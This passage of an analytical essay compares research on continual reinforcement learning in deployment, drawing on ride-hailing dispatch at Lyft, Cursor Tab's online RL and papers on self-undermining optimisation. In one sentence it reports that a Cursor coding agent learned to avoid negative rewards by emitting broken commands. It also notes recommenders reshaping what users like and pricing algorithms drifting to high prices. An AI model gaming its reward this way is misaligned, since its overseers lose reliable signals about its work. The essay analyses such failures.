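H is the last time step, and "do" means that someone sets the action deliberately instead of merely observing it. Logs may not reveal causes directly, so the algorithms test a statistical condition. Writing E for the other state variables and X′ for the next value of X, the condition is

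I(X′; [E, A] | X) = 0

The left side is the *conditional mutual information*. It is zero when E and A provide no information about X′ beyond what X provides. In a ride-hailing city, rain might follow a rainy hour 60% of the time wherever the company sends its drivers, so rain passes the test. The number of drivers waiting at the airport fails if it averages eight after the company sends drivers there and three otherwise.

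Some exogenous variables pass the test only when they are tested together with others. Suppose the number of people at the beach depends on the weather but not on the company. If the operator tests beach visitors alone, the test fails because the weather, now one of the other variables, helps predict the number of visitors. Weather and beach visitors pass as a pair. Trimponias and Dietterich prove that there is always one largest exogenous set, which contains all the others.

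Measured variables can also mix exogenous and controllable influences. Waiting times, for example, can depend on both rain and drivers' positions. The algorithms therefore look for exogenous combinations of variables. One first treats the whole state as exogenous, then removes one dimension at a time until the test succeeds. The other starts with nothing and adds one dimension at a time, which can be faster but may miss part of the largest exogenous set.

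The agent then predicts as much of its reward as it can from the exogenous variables and subtracts this prediction from the reward. If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a part that the agent can affect, the best policy stays the same, but the agent can learn it from less noisy rewards. In experiments on artificial problems, this made learning substantially faster. The agent still needs to observe the exogenous variables, because it should send drivers to different places when it rains.

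Operators need stronger evidence to identify what caused a change than to speed up an agent's learning. Trimponias and Dietterich note that passing the statistical test does not prove causal exogeneity. Their algorithms assume fixed dynamics and search only for linear combinations of the variables. They also measure dependence through correlations, which is exact for normally distributed data but may be wrong otherwise. The test covers only one time step, so if drivers change their hours a month after their earnings change, it will probably classify their hours as exogenous unless the state includes those past earnings.

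### Why logs may not reveal the cause

Suppose a ride-hailing company always sends 50 extra drivers to a stadium on concert nights and never on other nights. Its logs show 300 ride requests near the stadium on concert nights and 100 on other nights. The concerts may account for all 200 additional requests, or some or all of them may come from people who would have taken the bus if they hadn't seen the waiting cars. Any split between these two causes would produce the same logs, so recording another thousand concert nights would not show how many requests each one caused.

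The statistical test fails here too. Once the operator knows whether there is a concert, it also knows whether the company sent extra drivers, so the action adds no information. The test could therefore classify the number of requests as exogenous even if the waiting cars had attracted every additional rider. This is why the main correctness proof of Trimponias and Dietterich assumes that the data come from a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability in every state.

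The company can measure how many requests the extra drivers cause by keeping them away on a randomly chosen half of the concert nights. If there are 250 requests on those nights and 300 on the others, the extra drivers account for 50. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* studies hidden motor faults, which require deliberate tests for a similar reason, but those tests check whether anything has changed at all.

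Randomising actions on single nights still reveals only quick effects. Riders may sell their cars after a year of reliable service, but not after one evening with more drivers than usual. To measure slow responses like this, the company has to randomise whole policies over long periods, for example by using holdout cities.

### A code editor that retrains every two hours

Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the feature handles more than 400 million requests a day and that its developers use reinforcement learning to train it on which suggestions users accept and reject. Cursor reported in September 2025 that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

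If the 21% drop in suggestions and the 28% rise in acceptance rate are both relative to the previous version, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, they might have accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old version and 303 of 790 from the new one. The improvement was therefore mainly that users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. Comparing two versions of the model doesn't show whether frequent retraining was necessary.

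Behdin and colleagues report that deploying a version and collecting data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They note that this pace is partly due to the training method, which needs data from the current version of the model. The pace is not evidence that programmers or their code change every two hours.

Cursor Tab is trained on the reward from a single suggestion, whereas Lyft's algorithm counts earnings over the following hours. A suggestion may change how a programmer writes the rest of a file, or make them more likely to accept the next suggestion without reading it. The single-step objective ignores these effects, and a higher acceptance rate could result from either better suggestions or less careful users.

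### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues cite Lyft and Cursor as evidence that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument applies to what they call *measurable deployment*, where an agent can't find the optimal policy with its limited capacity, data and computing time but still receives a reliable reward signal. A program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn, but a ride-matching program can never represent everything that affects a city, so any policy it settles on will be wrong for some later situation. Freezing the policy wastes the information that rewards would provide about those errors.

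They accept that regular retraining is also a form of learning, but performance declines between retrainings, and people have to decide when the next one is due. They also reject the view that a frozen policy is safer, because a tested policy may become dangerous when conditions change. To make continual learning safer, they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch to.

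Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint. An agent had to swing the rod upright and keep it there while friction in the joint increased over 250,000 steps. The agent kept learning throughout, and every 30,000 steps they copied its policy and ran the copy without further updates. When friction stayed constant, the copies did as well as the learning agent once it had found a good policy. When friction increased, the copies fell behind because they had never learned to push hard enough. The pattern was the same over 30 runs.

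However, the friction increased over time regardless of what the agent did, so the experiment tests only exogenous change. If pushing harder had also worn out the joint, the learner might have ruined it sooner than a frozen policy would have, much as tracking ruined RoboToy's motors.

### The case against optimising alone

Trivedi and colleagues criticise a different habit, which is to train and test a system as if nobody will respond to it. A benchmark does not change when a system gets better at it, but customers, competitors and regulators do. They define the *train-test-deploy gap* as

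Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

where J_train is the policy's return under historical conditions and J_deploy is its return after others have adapted to it.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that optimisation can be *self-undermining*, meaning that a change which improves J_train makes J_deploy worse. In their opening scenario, rival AI systems make fake restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Suppose one more fake booking per user is worth 3 points on last year's data, but the restaurants' response costs 5. Training will favour more fake bookings, although each one lowers the deployed system's return by 2. They expect this problem to grow as systems become more capable, because the more a system gains from a pattern in other people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change it.

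They prove that this happens if the other parties' responses harm the system enough to outweigh the direct gain. The proof does not establish how often real responses meet those conditions. At Lyft, for instance, higher earnings could have led drivers to work longer hours, making the algorithm more successful than its tests predicted.

Trivedi and colleagues collect stronger evidence that people adapt than that their adaptation harms the system. Search engines and electricity grids are examples of both. Whenever a search engine's ranking rules change, website owners work out how to exploit the new rules, which makes rankings less useful. On electricity grids, automated devices that all respond to the same price can cause demand to swing up and down. But they also cite research showing that regular users of satellite navigation become worse at finding their own way. That harms the users, but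 it probably makes them use navigation apps more, so the system may do better by the company's measures.

### How each side can answer the other

Behdin and colleagues could reply that continual learning reduces the gap. An agent that keeps learning after deployment doesn't have to predict how people will respond, because its rewards already reflect their responses. Lyft's algorithm works among drivers and riders who make their own decisions, and the experiment found benefits for both groups and the company. Trivedi and colleagues also doubt that prediction would work, partly because people can change their behaviour in response to the prediction itself, which makes learning from actual results more attractive.

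Trivedi and colleagues could answer that an agent can learn from people's responses without recognising that it caused them. The simulated pricing algorithms kept learning from each other's behaviour until they charged customers high prices. Delays make the problem worse. If an agent retrains every two hours and users take 30 days to respond to one version, the resulting reward or penalty goes to a version 360 updates later.

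The reward signal may also be less reliable than Behdin and colleagues assume. They name click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback, but a recommender can raise its click-through rate by changing what its users like. According to a daily.dev summary of a later Cursor post, a coding agent that Cursor retrained every five hours learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken commands. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to signals that can be trusted, and this limit may exclude many of the systems they want to change.

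Trivedi and colleagues recommend *dynamic evaluation*, in which a system is tested against people or programs that adapt to it. They acknowledge that no existing method meets all their requirements. Designers must decide how the other parties learn and how far each side models the other. Simulated customers also may not respond as real ones would. Lyft avoided that problem by experimenting on its actual market, but its switchback blocks were too short to show how people would respond over months.

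The two papers' recommendations are compatible, because an agent can keep learning while accounting for how others respond to it. But those responses are harder to measure when the policy keeps changing. A company could therefore compare learning methods instead of fixed policies. For example, it could run the new algorithm for a year, updating its values every few seconds in most cities and once a week in the others. The company could then measure what continuous learning adds after drivers and riders have had time to respond, which is not possible from Lyft's experiment or Cursor's figures.
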